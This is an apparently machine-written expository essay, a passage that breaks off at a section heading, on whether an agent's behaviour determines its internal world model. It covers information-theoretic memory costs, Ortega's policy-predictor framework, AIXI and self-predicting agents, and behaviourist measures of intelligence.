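# Whether an agent's behaviour determines its internal model, and what memory costs in bits

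## Agents, environments and what counts as behaviour

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is a system that takes in observations and produces actions. Its environment is whatever supplies the observations and receives the actions. A chess program, a warehouse robot, a mouse in a maze and even a thermostat all fit this description. Some agents also have an internal model, which is information that could be used to predict what follows from each action. A chess program that searches ahead contains the rules of the game, but a thermostat made from a bending metal strip seems to contain no such information.

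An outsider usually sees only an agent's observations and actions. It is unclear how much they can work out from these about what is inside the agent, and in particular whether two agents that behave alike must also expect the same things to happen. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) call it an open challenge to understand what trained agents effectively model. A model takes up memory, and so does a record of the past. Both can be measured in bits, so we can compare how much an agent stores with how much its actions require.

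### The exchange of actions and observations

Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, counts anything with an observable stream of inputs and outputs as an autonomous system, even a calculator or a human cell. The system's environment is another autonomous system. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, make the symmetry between agent and environment exact. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment. Calling one side the "agent" is a convention, and Ortega uses the name for the side that the designer builds.

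Suppose that at each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. Actions and observations each come from a finite set with at least two members.

1. The history $h_t$ is the sequence $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$ of everything exchanged so far.
2. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ gives the probability of each next action after every possible history.
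3. The environment $\mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ gives the true probability of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken.
4. The predictor $q(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ gives the agent's own probability for that same observation.

The environment and the predictor have the same mathematical form and differ only in whose probabilities they are. Ortega interprets the policy's probabilities as propensities and the predictor's as plausibilities. He says that an agent "knows" its environment when $q$ and $\mu$ agree after every history, but adds that real agents rarely meet this condition.

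Multiplying the terms step by step gives the probability of a whole history:

$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_T o_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\,\mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Suppose its sensor returns only "cold" or "warm", its rule is to start with the heater on before any reading, and a faulty switch does the opposite of the rule one time in ten. Suppose also that the next reading is warm with probability 0.8 if the heater is on and 0.4 if it is off. In the run "on, cold, on, warm, off, cold", all three actions follow the rule, so the policy terms multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The room's terms are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.096. The probability of the whole run is 0.729 × 0.096, or about 0.07.

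The textbook's version of the formula uses the current state instead of the history, and adds a starting probability for the first state. This is the special case where the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

The predictor $q$ does not appear in the product. It can affect events only by influencing the policy, and it may not do so. For example, a device may display a forecast that has no effect on its switch.

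### Four things called behaviour

Writers use the word "behaviour" for at least four different things, and their disagreements about what behaviour reveals often depend on which one they mean.

The least evidence an outsider can have is one run, such as the six symbols above. A timer with no sensor that cycles "on, on, off" would produce the same three actions with certainty, while the thermostat with the faulty switch would produce them with probability 0.729. On this evidence alone, the timer is the slightly better explanation. Anyone who still prefers the thermostat is relying on other knowledge, perhaps about which devices people usually mount on walls. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) take a single trajectory and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the system is a "device", which they describe by its input-output rule, or an "agent", which they describe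 by what it optimises. They give the two descriptions equal prior probability. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they place the thermostat on the borderline between the two, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

Next come the statistics of many runs in one environment. Let both machines run for many days in the same room and the timer soon drops out. Its first "on" warms the room in four runs out of five, and it then heats the warm room again, which the thermostat does only when its switch fails. With enough runs an observer learns the probability of every history that can occur in this room, and from those the policy's response to each of them. (One very long run can stand in for many short ones, but only if nothing early in the run changes the agent for good. An agent that learns will usually break that condition.)

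Even perfect statistics don't show how an agent would respond to observations it never receives. Suppose the sensor can also return a third reading, "error", but never does in this house. Two thermostats could differ only in how they respond to an error: one would leave the heater off to prevent overheating, and the other would turn it on to keep the pipes from freezing. In this house their statistics would be identical. The statistics can also leave out some of the room's responses. A thermostat with a reliable switch never leaves the heater off in a cold room, so its runs contain no evidence of what the room would do then. Baltieri and colleagues therefore separate the realised joint process, meaning the histories that agent and environment actually generate together, from the agent's responses to every possible sequence of observations.

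Those responses make up the whole policy. To tell the two thermostats apart, someone has to disconnect the sensor and feed in an error by hand. The sensor has to be disconnected because the agent's past actions otherwise keep influencing its future observations through the room. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) identifies this feedback as a complication in isolating the agent or its environment. The whole policy is also too large to test in full. With two actions and three readings, there are $6^{10}$ histories of ten steps, which is over 60 million. Anyone who takes the whole policy as given is assuming more than an ordinary experiment could supply, although someone who has the agent's code may get much closer.

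An agent's whole policy leaves out the mechanism that produces its actions. *Lifeworld Analysis* describes a policy as a model of what an agent does in each state, not of how the agent does it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes two agents that act identically, although one selects a decision rule for its own sake and the other selects each action for its immediate payoff.

The whole policy also depends on where one draws the line around the agent. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. *Discovering Agents* (2022) therefore does not count the thermostat alone as an agent, but does count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. The thermostat's own policy is still complete, since it already includes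 the response "on" after a long run of cold readings with the heater running. The designers' response belongs to the larger system, which has a different policy.

So far the thermostat has had one fixed aim. If we add a dial that lets a user set the aim, the outsider can observe the policy under every goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines agents this way, as goal-conditioned policies, which take a stated goal as a further input. The paper's goals are conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal can and often does combine several conditions in order or with "or". A competent thermostat set to "warm at the next reading" turns the heater on, because that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If it is set to "cold at the next reading", it turns the heater off, because that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.6,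 and an outsider would never have seen this response with the aim fixed at warmth.

Formally, the dial is another sensor, and a goal-conditioned policy is an ordinary policy with more inputs. The outsider can infer more from this policy's actions because they know which goal each setting specifies and can compare the action with that goal. If the markings on the dial wore off, the agent would respond in the same way, but the outsider could infer much less from its responses.

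### Bits, with a coin

A biased coin can illustrate all the measures needed to discuss memory. Suppose it lands heads one time in four. By the standard rule, which Scarlett (2025) derives from a few simple requirements in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, an outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. This is also its code length, the number of binary digits an ideal code uses for it. Heads carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits and tails carries $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits.

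Entropy is the average of these costs, weighted by how often each outcome occurs:

$$H = \tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.415 \approx 0.811 \text{ bits per toss}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a coin that always lands the same way has 0. A coin that lands tails with probability 3/4 has an entropy of about 0.811 bits. The ideal code length for tails is 0.415 of a digit, which no code can use for a single toss, but a code can encode tosses in pairs. One such code writes two tails as 0, tails-heads as 10, heads-tails as 110 and two heads as 111. The pairs have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the average length is (9 + 6 + 9 + 3)/16 = 27/16 digits per pair, or about 0.844 per toss. Longer groups can bring the average as close to 0.811 as one likes, but never below it.

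Now suppose that someone believes the coin is fair and chooses a code accordingly. They spend 1 bit per toss where 0.811 would have done. The excess, 0.189 bits, is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the believed ones:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P$ is the truth and $Q$ the belief, and the order matters. If the coin is fair and the believer expects heads one time in four, the average code length is (2 + 0.415)/2 ≈ 1.208 bits, which is 0.208 more than with the correct belief. If the believer gives heads zero probability, the code length is infinite the first time heads comes up. For an agent, the toss is the next observation, $P$ is the environment and $Q$ is the predictor, so relative entropy is the average number of extra bits per observation due to a wrong predictor.

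Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the average entropy that remains once the first is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin toss and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in four. The report reduces the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, so it carries 0.189 bits about the toss. Mutual information is symmetric, so the toss also carries 0.189 bits about the report. It can never exceed $\log_2$ of the number of values that either variable can take. A memory with four settings therefore carries at most 2 bits about anything, however long the agent's history is.

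The same calculation works for the thermostat. Just after an "on", the next reading is cold with probability 0.2, so the next action is "on" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and its entropy is 0.827 bits. Once the reading is known, the only remaining uncertainty is the 0.469 bits from the faulty switch. The reading therefore gives about 0.36 bits of information about the thermostat's next action, compared with zero for the timer.

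Over a long run the sum is less simple, because observations and actions influence each other. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, measures the flow of information in each direction separately. The two flows add up to the mutual information between the whole sequence of observations and the whole sequence of actions. Abel and colleagues build on this measure and call the flow from observations to actions the agent's plasticity.

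These quantities depend only on an event's probability, as Scarlett stresses, not on its importance. News of a fire and news of a lottery draw carry the same number of bits if the two events were equally likely, regardless of how useful each is to the agent.

### When observations do not show the whole state

So far, the thermostat's sensor has been accurate. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, point out that agents in real environments rarely have complete information about the environment's state. An environment is partially observable when observations do not reveal its full state. The latest reading may then not be enough to act on, and earlier readings can help.

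An agent in this position can keep a belief state, which Rodriguez, Parr and Koller define as a probability distribution over the underlying states. Suppose that the sensor is right four times out of five, that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and that it does not change between readings. Each cold reading multiplies the odds on "cold" by four. The odds are 4 to 1 after one such reading (a probability of 0.8), 16 to 1 after two (about 0.94) and 64 to 1 after three (about 0.98). The agent can discard each reading after updating the probability, because that one number contains all the information the readings provide about the room.

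An agent's belief can be a single number and still take infinitely many values. Baltieri and colleagues give an example with one hidden bit, which the agent sees only through noise. One action resets the bit to a fair coin toss, and the other holds it fixed. Arbitrarily long holds lead to infinitely many different beliefs, but their example controller never holds more than twice before it resets, so only finitely many beliefs arise when it runs. A model that covers everything the agent could do may need unlimited memory even when a model of what it actually does needs little. In large problems, even one full belief state can be too big to compute or represent, so Rodriguez and colleagues use approximate ones.

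### The question and three answers

Views differ on when an agent's behaviour, in any of the four senses, determines what the agent expects to observe. On one view, an agent is a policy plus a predictor, so two agents with the same policy can expect different things. On another, an agent is just its behaviour, so there is no further fact about what it expects once the behaviour is fixed. Richens and colleagues defend a third view, that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model and that its policy determines that model.

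## An agent as a policy paired with a predictor

Ortega's thesis clearly sets out the view that an agent has two parts, a policy, which it calls the output model, and a predictor, which it calls the input model. Together they form an input/output (I/O) model.

According to Ortega, the policy, or output model, completely describes an agent's behaviour but gives no insight into what the agent is trying to accomplish. Suppose a driver always takes the longer of two roads home. She may expect traffic on the short road, or she may like the view from the long one. Her turns are the same either way, so we also need the predictor, which describes what she expects, before we can call the detour a mistake.

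### Why the predictor drops out

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, define an I/O system as a probability distribution over endless sequences of alternating actions and observations. The agent $\mathbf{P}$ is one such system and the environment $\mathbf{Q}$ is another, so each contains probabilities for both kinds of symbol, although it produces only one kind. An interaction system $(\mathbf{P}, \mathbf{Q})$ couples them. The probabilities that then govern what happens form the generative distribution $\mathbf{G}$:

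$$\mathbf{G}(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) = \mathbf{P}(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$$

$$\mathbf{G}(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) = \mathbf{Q}(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The agent's predictor is absent, as it was from the earlier formula for the probability of a history. So are the environment's probabilities for actions, which would be predictions about the agent. (If the environment contains an opponent at cards, they might be the opponent's guesses about the agent's next move.)

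Now take two agents that have the same policy but different predictors, and put each of them into the same environment.

1. At the start, both agents give every possible first action the same probability.
2. Once an agent has acted, the environment supplies the first observation. Its probabilities depend on the action and not on which agent took it, so every one-step history is equally likely with either agent.
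3. Suppose that every history of $t-1$ steps is equally likely with either agent. To get the probability of a history one step longer, we multiply by the probability of the next action, which the agents share, and by the probability of the next observation, which comes from the environment. So every history of $t$ steps is equally likely too.

Repeating step 3 covers histories of any length. The argument puts no condition on the environment, so it holds in every environment, including one where an experimenter feeds in observations by hand. Being able to set the agents' goals doesn't help the experimenter tell them apart, provided that both agents respond to every goal in the same way.

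Suppose a source emits 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, whatever the agents do. Two agents, High and Low, each have a left and a right button, and both always press left. High always expects a 1 with probability 0.9, and Low always expects a 1 with probability 0.1. The run 1, 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729, whichever agent is pressing the button. High's predictor also gives the run a probability of 0.0729, but Low's gives it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009, which is 81 times too small. Nobody could discover Low's error by watching it press the button, because High presses the same one every time.

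In Ortega's sense, High "knows" its environment and Low doesn't. If we replace the source with one that emits 1 only one time in ten, Low becomes the agent that knows, although nothing inside either agent has changed and both still press left. Knowledge in this sense is a match between the predictor and the environment, regardless of the policy.

However, this argument depends on the assumption that High and Low are two different agents. A critic could accept that no history can separate them and conclude that they are one agent described in two ways. To answer the critic, a defender of the two-part view has to identify something that the predictor does.

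### Policies computed from predictions

The obvious work for a predictor is choosing actions. The standard method, which Ortega sets out in detail, is to give the agent a utility function $U$, a number for how desirable each complete history is, and then to choose the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{h_T} U(h_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\, q(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

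The product looks like the probability of a history, with the agent's predictor $q$ in place of the environment, so the agent is averaging over the world as it expects it to be. It can find its policy by working backwards from the end. It first labels each complete history with its utility. It then labels each point where an observation is due with the average of the labels that follow, weighted by $q$, and each point where it has to act with the largest label that follows. At each of these action points, the policy chooses the action that leads to the largest label.

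So the predictor and the goal together determine the policy, apart from ties, but the policy and the goal don't determine the predictor. Suppose an agent bets on the next symbol from the source and gets 1 point if it is right. If it expects a 1 with probability 0.6, a bet on 1 is worth 0.6 points and a bet on 0 is worth 0.4. If it expects a 1 with probability 0.9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 0.1. It bets on 1 in both cases, and would do so at any probability above one half. Someone who knows the agent's goal and sees its bet learns only which symbol the agent thinks is more likely.

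The two versions of the agent also do equally well. With the nine-in-ten source, each wins 0.9 points per bet on average, although one of them expected only 0.6. Ortega shows that when an agent knows its environment, the utility it expects equals the utility it gets on average. When it doesn't, he says, little can be said about how the two compare. The agent that expected 0.6 does better than that here, but with a source that emits 1 four times in ten, it would still bet on 1 and would average only 0.4.

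This is compatible with Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem that if a decision maker's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, exactly one probability distribution represents their beliefs, and their utility function is unique up to a choice of scale. The theorem starts from a ranking of all possible acts, including elaborate bets that nobody will ever offer, whereas a policy shows only which of the available acts ranks highest. Savage's axioms also imply that there are infinitely many states of the world, which lets the decision maker compare acts as finely as one likes. Our agent has only two possible bets, and one comparison between them can't determine an exact probability.

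Learning might make an agent's internal model easier to infer from its behaviour, since a learner has to respond to a long series of different histories. Ortega's example of a learning predictor is the rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(t+2)$ after $h$ heads in $t$ tosses. This is the fraction of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the tosses. Suppose two betting agents use this method with different imaginary counts. One starts with two 1s and one 0, so it first expects a 1 with probability 2/3. The other starts with nine 1s and eight 0s, so its first probability is 9/17, or about 0.53. After ten symbols, nine of them 1s, the probabilities they give to a 1 are 11/13 (about 0.85) and 18/27 (about 0.67).

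Each agent bets on whichever symbol has the higher total count. Both start with 1s ahead by one, and every new symbol changes both leads by the same amount, so they place the same bet after every history if they break ties in the same way. But their predictions differ except when both are one half. Even the whole policy of a learning agent with a known goal can therefore fail to determine its predictor.

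### AIXI

The most ambitious agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a theoretical ideal. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give its definition in a form that makes the two parts easy to see. Its predictor, $\xi$, is a weighted average of many candidate environments:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{t-1})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$$

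Here $e_t$ is a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward, each $\nu$ is a candidate environment, and $w$ is its current weight. After each percept, AIXI multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave that percept, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave it. For example, there might be two candidates with equal weights, one emitting 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The mixture then first predicts a 1 with probability 0.5. After one 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the prediction rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second 1, it is about 0.89.

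AIXI's candidates include every environment a computer program could simulate, and simpler ones get a larger starting weight. Its policy is to take the action with the highest expected future reward under $\xi$, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a standard for agents they can build.

Every action AIXI takes depends on its predictor, but its policy doesn't determine that predictor. Over any fixed number of steps, AIXI faces finitely many histories and makes finitely many comparisons between actions. Unless some of those comparisons are exact ties, a small enough change in the starting weights will alter its predictions without altering any of its choices.

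### Agents that also predict themselves

AIXI predicts percepts, but not its own actions. Catt and colleagues define a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts both. Alongside the mixture of environments, it keeps a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, and treats its own past actions as evidence about which policy it is running. To choose an action it doesn't search through all its possible future plans. It asks how much reward would follow from each action if it then behaved as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the best:

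$$\pi_S(h_{t-1}) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{t-1}, a)$$

$Q$ is the expected future reward. Because the agent picks the best action rather than the one its self-model predicted, it acts slightly better than predicted. The new action then becomes data for the self-model, which learns to predict such improvements.

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's over time. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two. One assumption is that the candidates in $\zeta$ include Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues left open how to build such a set, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) has since shown two ways to do so. If the assumptions hold, an observer who starts watching late and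 measures only reward can't tell whether the agent contains a model of itself.

Meulemans and colleagues also merge the two mixtures into a single mixture of candidate "universes", each of which contains both the agent and its surroundings. Their embedded agents use this mixture to predict both actions and percepts. An action or a percept can change an embedded agent's beliefs about both its policy and its environment, whereas in Self-AIXI actions change only the beliefs about the policy and percepts change only the beliefs about the environment.

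A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows the difference. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and a lone cooperator scores 0. An agent that gives its twin a probability of 0.5 of cooperating, regardless of its own choice, expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. An embedded agent that thinks its twin will match its choice with probability 0.99 expects 2.97 from cooperating and 1.04 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the embedded agent initially thought it was equally likely to take either action, it also gave the twin's cooperation a probability of 0.5, so the agents differ in what they predict *given* each of their own actions.

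An embedded agent's self-model can still be idle. Meulemans and colleagues note that an embedded agent that plans fully ahead ignores its self-model when it chooses, because it is optimising its own actions and doesn't need to forecast them. They prove that the self-model still converges on the agent's true policy if the mixture gives some weight to the true universe. (Their agents that plan only a few steps ahead do use the self-model, to estimate what happens after those steps.) A predictor can therefore become accurate without influencing behaviour, so an idle predictor need not be an arbitrary label.

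Meulemans and colleagues add that one could trivially build an ordinary agent that acts exactly like the embedded one, by giving it a single candidate environment, the one implied by the embedded agent's predictions. The two agents would have the same policy and predictor, but the ordinary agent would be certain which environment it was in, while the embedded agent would still be weighing many universes. Ortega allows for this difference by separating an agent's predictor from the "belief model" behind it, and compares the step from beliefs to predictions with compiling a program into machine code. Different programs can compile to the same code, so someone who knew both the policy and the predictor might still not know what the agent believed.

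### When the predictor is wrong about its own agent

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own actions as evidence. Ortega and Braun argue that it shouldn't, because an agent learns about the environment from its observations but learns nothing new from an action it generated itself. They compare the mistake to that of a statistician who simulates a data point from her own model, then updates the model as if she had measured that point. They say an agent should treat its actions as interventions and update on the consequences.

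Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe what can go wrong when a model learns to predict experts' actions and then does whatever it predicts an expert would do. Suppose a stock trader with private information always buys before the price rises and sells before it falls. A model trained only on the trades and profits learns, correctly, that the trader's purchases lead to profit. When the model itself buys, it again predicts a profit, although it has no private information and its purchase is no better than a guess. They call this an auto-suggestive delusion, following earlier work by Ortega and others.

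I don't think this refutes the account of embedded agents, whose predictions come to reflect their own actions if the mixture gives weight to the true universe.

The trader's purchases were good evidence of a price rise, and a twin's choice is good evidence of its copy's choice. The trained model goes wrong because it applies a correlation from the trader's actions to its own, where the correlation no longer holds.

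Douglas and colleagues mainly study a related fault, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. Their example is a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. Playing a heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose we train a perfect predictor on players who choose at random. Among these players, an opening diamond leads to a win one time in four and an opening heart one time in two, so one third of the winners opened with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. If we build an agent by conditioning the predictor on a win and sampling its moves, the agent opens with a heart two times in three. When it opens with a diamond, it always plays diamonds in the remaining rounds, because every winner who opened that way did so. The agent is therefore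 certain to win after an opening diamond, although the predictor gives that opening a one in four chance. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, since the predictions about the random players were already correct.

To measure the fault, Douglas and colleagues compare a policy $\pi$ with the policy $\pi'$ that results from conditioning on success. The incoherence is the relative entropy between the two, added up over all states:

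$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{s} D\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

For the random players, the first round contributes about 0.08 bits. Each later round on the all-diamond path contributes a full bit, because conditioning on success makes a 50/50 choice certain.

The remedy is to retrain the predictor on the agent's own games and condition on success again. In the card game, the chance of an opening diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, the odds doubling each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy and the incoherence shrinks to zero.

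Self-AIXI could have a similar problem. If its self-model predicted random play after a diamond, the agent would open with a heart and might never see evidence that it would play well after a diamond. Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent would not do much worse after the actions it avoids than after those it takes. They conjecture that this holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic sets of environments.

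Experiments by Douglas and colleagues give the remedy qualified support. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against random moves. With a draw counting as half a win, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. The measured gap between the conditioned and unconditioned models fell after one round and then rose, ending slightly higher than it began for games in which the model moved first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it does mean that better play is poor evidence of a more coherent predictor.

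Another of their experiments separates prediction from performance more sharply. A model had to open a padlock with 15 switches after watching experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, but the other five varied and the model had to guess them. At first it predicted that its guesses would open the lock, as the experts' moves had. Retraining on its own attempts cut the measured error in this prediction almost eightfold, from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%. An observer who saw only the success rate would hardly have noticed the predictor's improvement, though the policy may also have changed in ways that the success rate doesn't capture.

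### Is an idle predictor a belief?

In all these agents, the predictor at least sometimes affects what the agent does. Low's predictor never does, so the critic objects that Low has no expectation about the source at all. Storing the number 0.1 in memory doesn't make it an expectation, just as storing a serial number wouldn't.

The objection has a respectable history. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, defends a view in this tradition and explains how it turns preferences into numbers. Take a ticket that pays $1 if some claim $p$ is true and nothing otherwise. The strength of someone's belief in $p$ is then the position of the ticket's value between the value of nothing and the value of the dollar:

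$$P(p) = \frac{U(\text{ticket}) - U(\$0)}{U(\$1) - U(\$0)}$$

If the ticket's value is two thirds of the way up, the belief has a strength of 2/3. Elliott thinks this link with preference is uniquely important for explaining why we can measure beliefs with numbers at all, though he doesn't offer it as a definition and accepts that it has counterexamples. His claim challenges the two-part view, because if Low's prediction has no connection with anything Low would choose, it is hard to say what makes it a belief of strength 0.1 and not 0.3.

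The best-known counterexample comes from Eriksson and Hájek. They imagine a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest is across the valley but is indifferent among all things, and so has no reason to bet on it. If such a monk is possible, there can be belief without preference. Elliott grants that the example refutes any theory that reduces beliefs to the preferences a person has at a given time, but he doubts that many people ever held such a theory. He argues that theories that tie belief closely to preference in other ways can allow for the monk.

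Idle beliefs seem plausible in the monk's case partly because we imagine the rest of his mind. He could tell us about the mountain, and he would be surprised if the clouds parted and it wasn't there. A defender of idle predictors can look for similar signs of belief in a machine.

The simplest sign of an agent's prediction is a report. If High displays "0.9" and Low displays "0.1", we can tell them apart. But a display is an output, and if we count it among the agent's actions, High and Low no longer have the same policy. A designer could also make Low display "0.9" while its predictor stayed at 0.1, so a report is evidence about the predictor only if we have some reason to think the predictor causes it.

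Learning gives a better reply, but only when the training comes from outside the agent. If an agent learns during a run and this changes its actions, its whole policy already includes the change, since it covers the response to every history. But suppose High and Low are neural networks that use the same connections for predictions and button presses, and an engineer adjusts each network to reduce its errors about the source. High needs almost no adjustment, while Low needs a lot and may end up pressing a different button. The two policies were identical before training, so they did not determine what training would do. A larger agent that included the engineer would have a policy that covers the training, but it would not be the agent we are discussing.

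A new goal can also reveal the difference. If the two betting agents are offered a ticket for 0.75 points that pays 1 point if the next symbol is a 1, the agent that gives a 1 probability 0.9 expects to gain 0.15 points and buys it, while the agent that gives it 0.6 expects to lose 0.15 and declines. The observer has to know the goal, since a difference in what the agents want could produce the same choices. This reply concedes something to Ramsey, because it defends the predictor by pointing to what the agent *would* do, and being prepared to act in a certain way is already a matter of what one would do. The reply works only if the agent uses the same predictor when its goal changes. If Low is wired to press left under every goal, a new goal will not reveal any difference.

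The remaining reply relies on the length of the agent's records rather than on choice. Ortega models an agent's experience as a binary tape, to which the agent adds a string of digits for each new action or observation. The agent's own probabilities set the lengths of these strings, so High's records of the nine-in-ten source would be much shorter than Low's, even though both describe the same run. This also offers an answer to Elliott's question about numbers, because a code that uses about 3.3 bits for each 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.1 and not 0.3. The answer holds only if the agent keeps such records and its predictor sets their length. If Low's 0.1 isn't connected to anything like this, the critic is right that it is just a number in memory.

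## An agent as its behaviour alone

The critic's objection to Low applies to every agent. On this view, saying what an agent expects is only a way of describing how it acts, and any difference between two agents with the same policy does not matter.

One argument for the view is that if two agents behave identically, a difference between their predictors can't affect the world through their actions. A computer also gives off heat and takes time to answer, but a behaviourist who cares about these can count them as outputs. The view also covers systems that nobody can inspect, or that nobody would understand if they did. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) allow an agent to be a program, a function that no computer could calculate, or a person pressing keys.

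Legg and Hutter also object to defining intelligence by a list of ingredients such as reasoning, planning and learning. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a machine might get the same effect from capacities that humans lack. They leave efficiency out of their definition too. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

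### A score for policies

After comparing definitions from psychology, Legg and Hutter settle on intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they add a reward to each observation, so that every environment comes with its own goal. The intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the average total reward the policy collects in environment $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that never gives a total reward above 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

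One of their environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom at step $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but at the next step the agent slides down whatever it does and receives $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of that next step. An agent that looks only one step ahead rests forever, for a total reward of 1/16. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs whenever it can and gets 1/3. A machine with its "climb" button taped down also gets 1/3, without any foresight. But the taped machine does badly in most other environments, so the score distinguishes it from the planner without any need to check whether either contains a plan.

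Breadth affects an agent's score a lot. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment with a small weight. AIXI, whose predictor starts with the same weights, gets the highest possible score.

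The formula depends on the agent only through its policy, so High and Low get the same score whatever they expect from the source. Legg and Hutter accept the consequences, including that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it scored well. They apply the same reasoning to understanding, and say it isn't clear how to define understanding if it had no measurable effects.

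One of Legg and Hutter's examples seems to bring expectations back in. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note each time the player answers yes. By the thirteenth note a clever player always answers yes, and the questioner shoots him for it. A dim player who happened to answer no would have survived. Legg and Hutter think yes was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. But their formula gets this result without referring to the player's knowledge. The expectations are in the weights the examiner gives to different games, so the player needn't have any. Games in which "yes" keeps paying are simpler than games with a gun in round thirteen, so they have more weight, and always answering yes scores better on average.

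These weights are the most disputed part of the measure. They depend on the programming language used to measure $K$, and a change of language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the language is simple, but they admit that nobody has an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, as a reason for the weights.

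McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score also depends on rewards that someone outside the agent has to specify. This dependence matters more for the present question, because the score measures how well a policy serves the examiner's goals, without attributing goals or beliefs to the agent.

### The intentional stance

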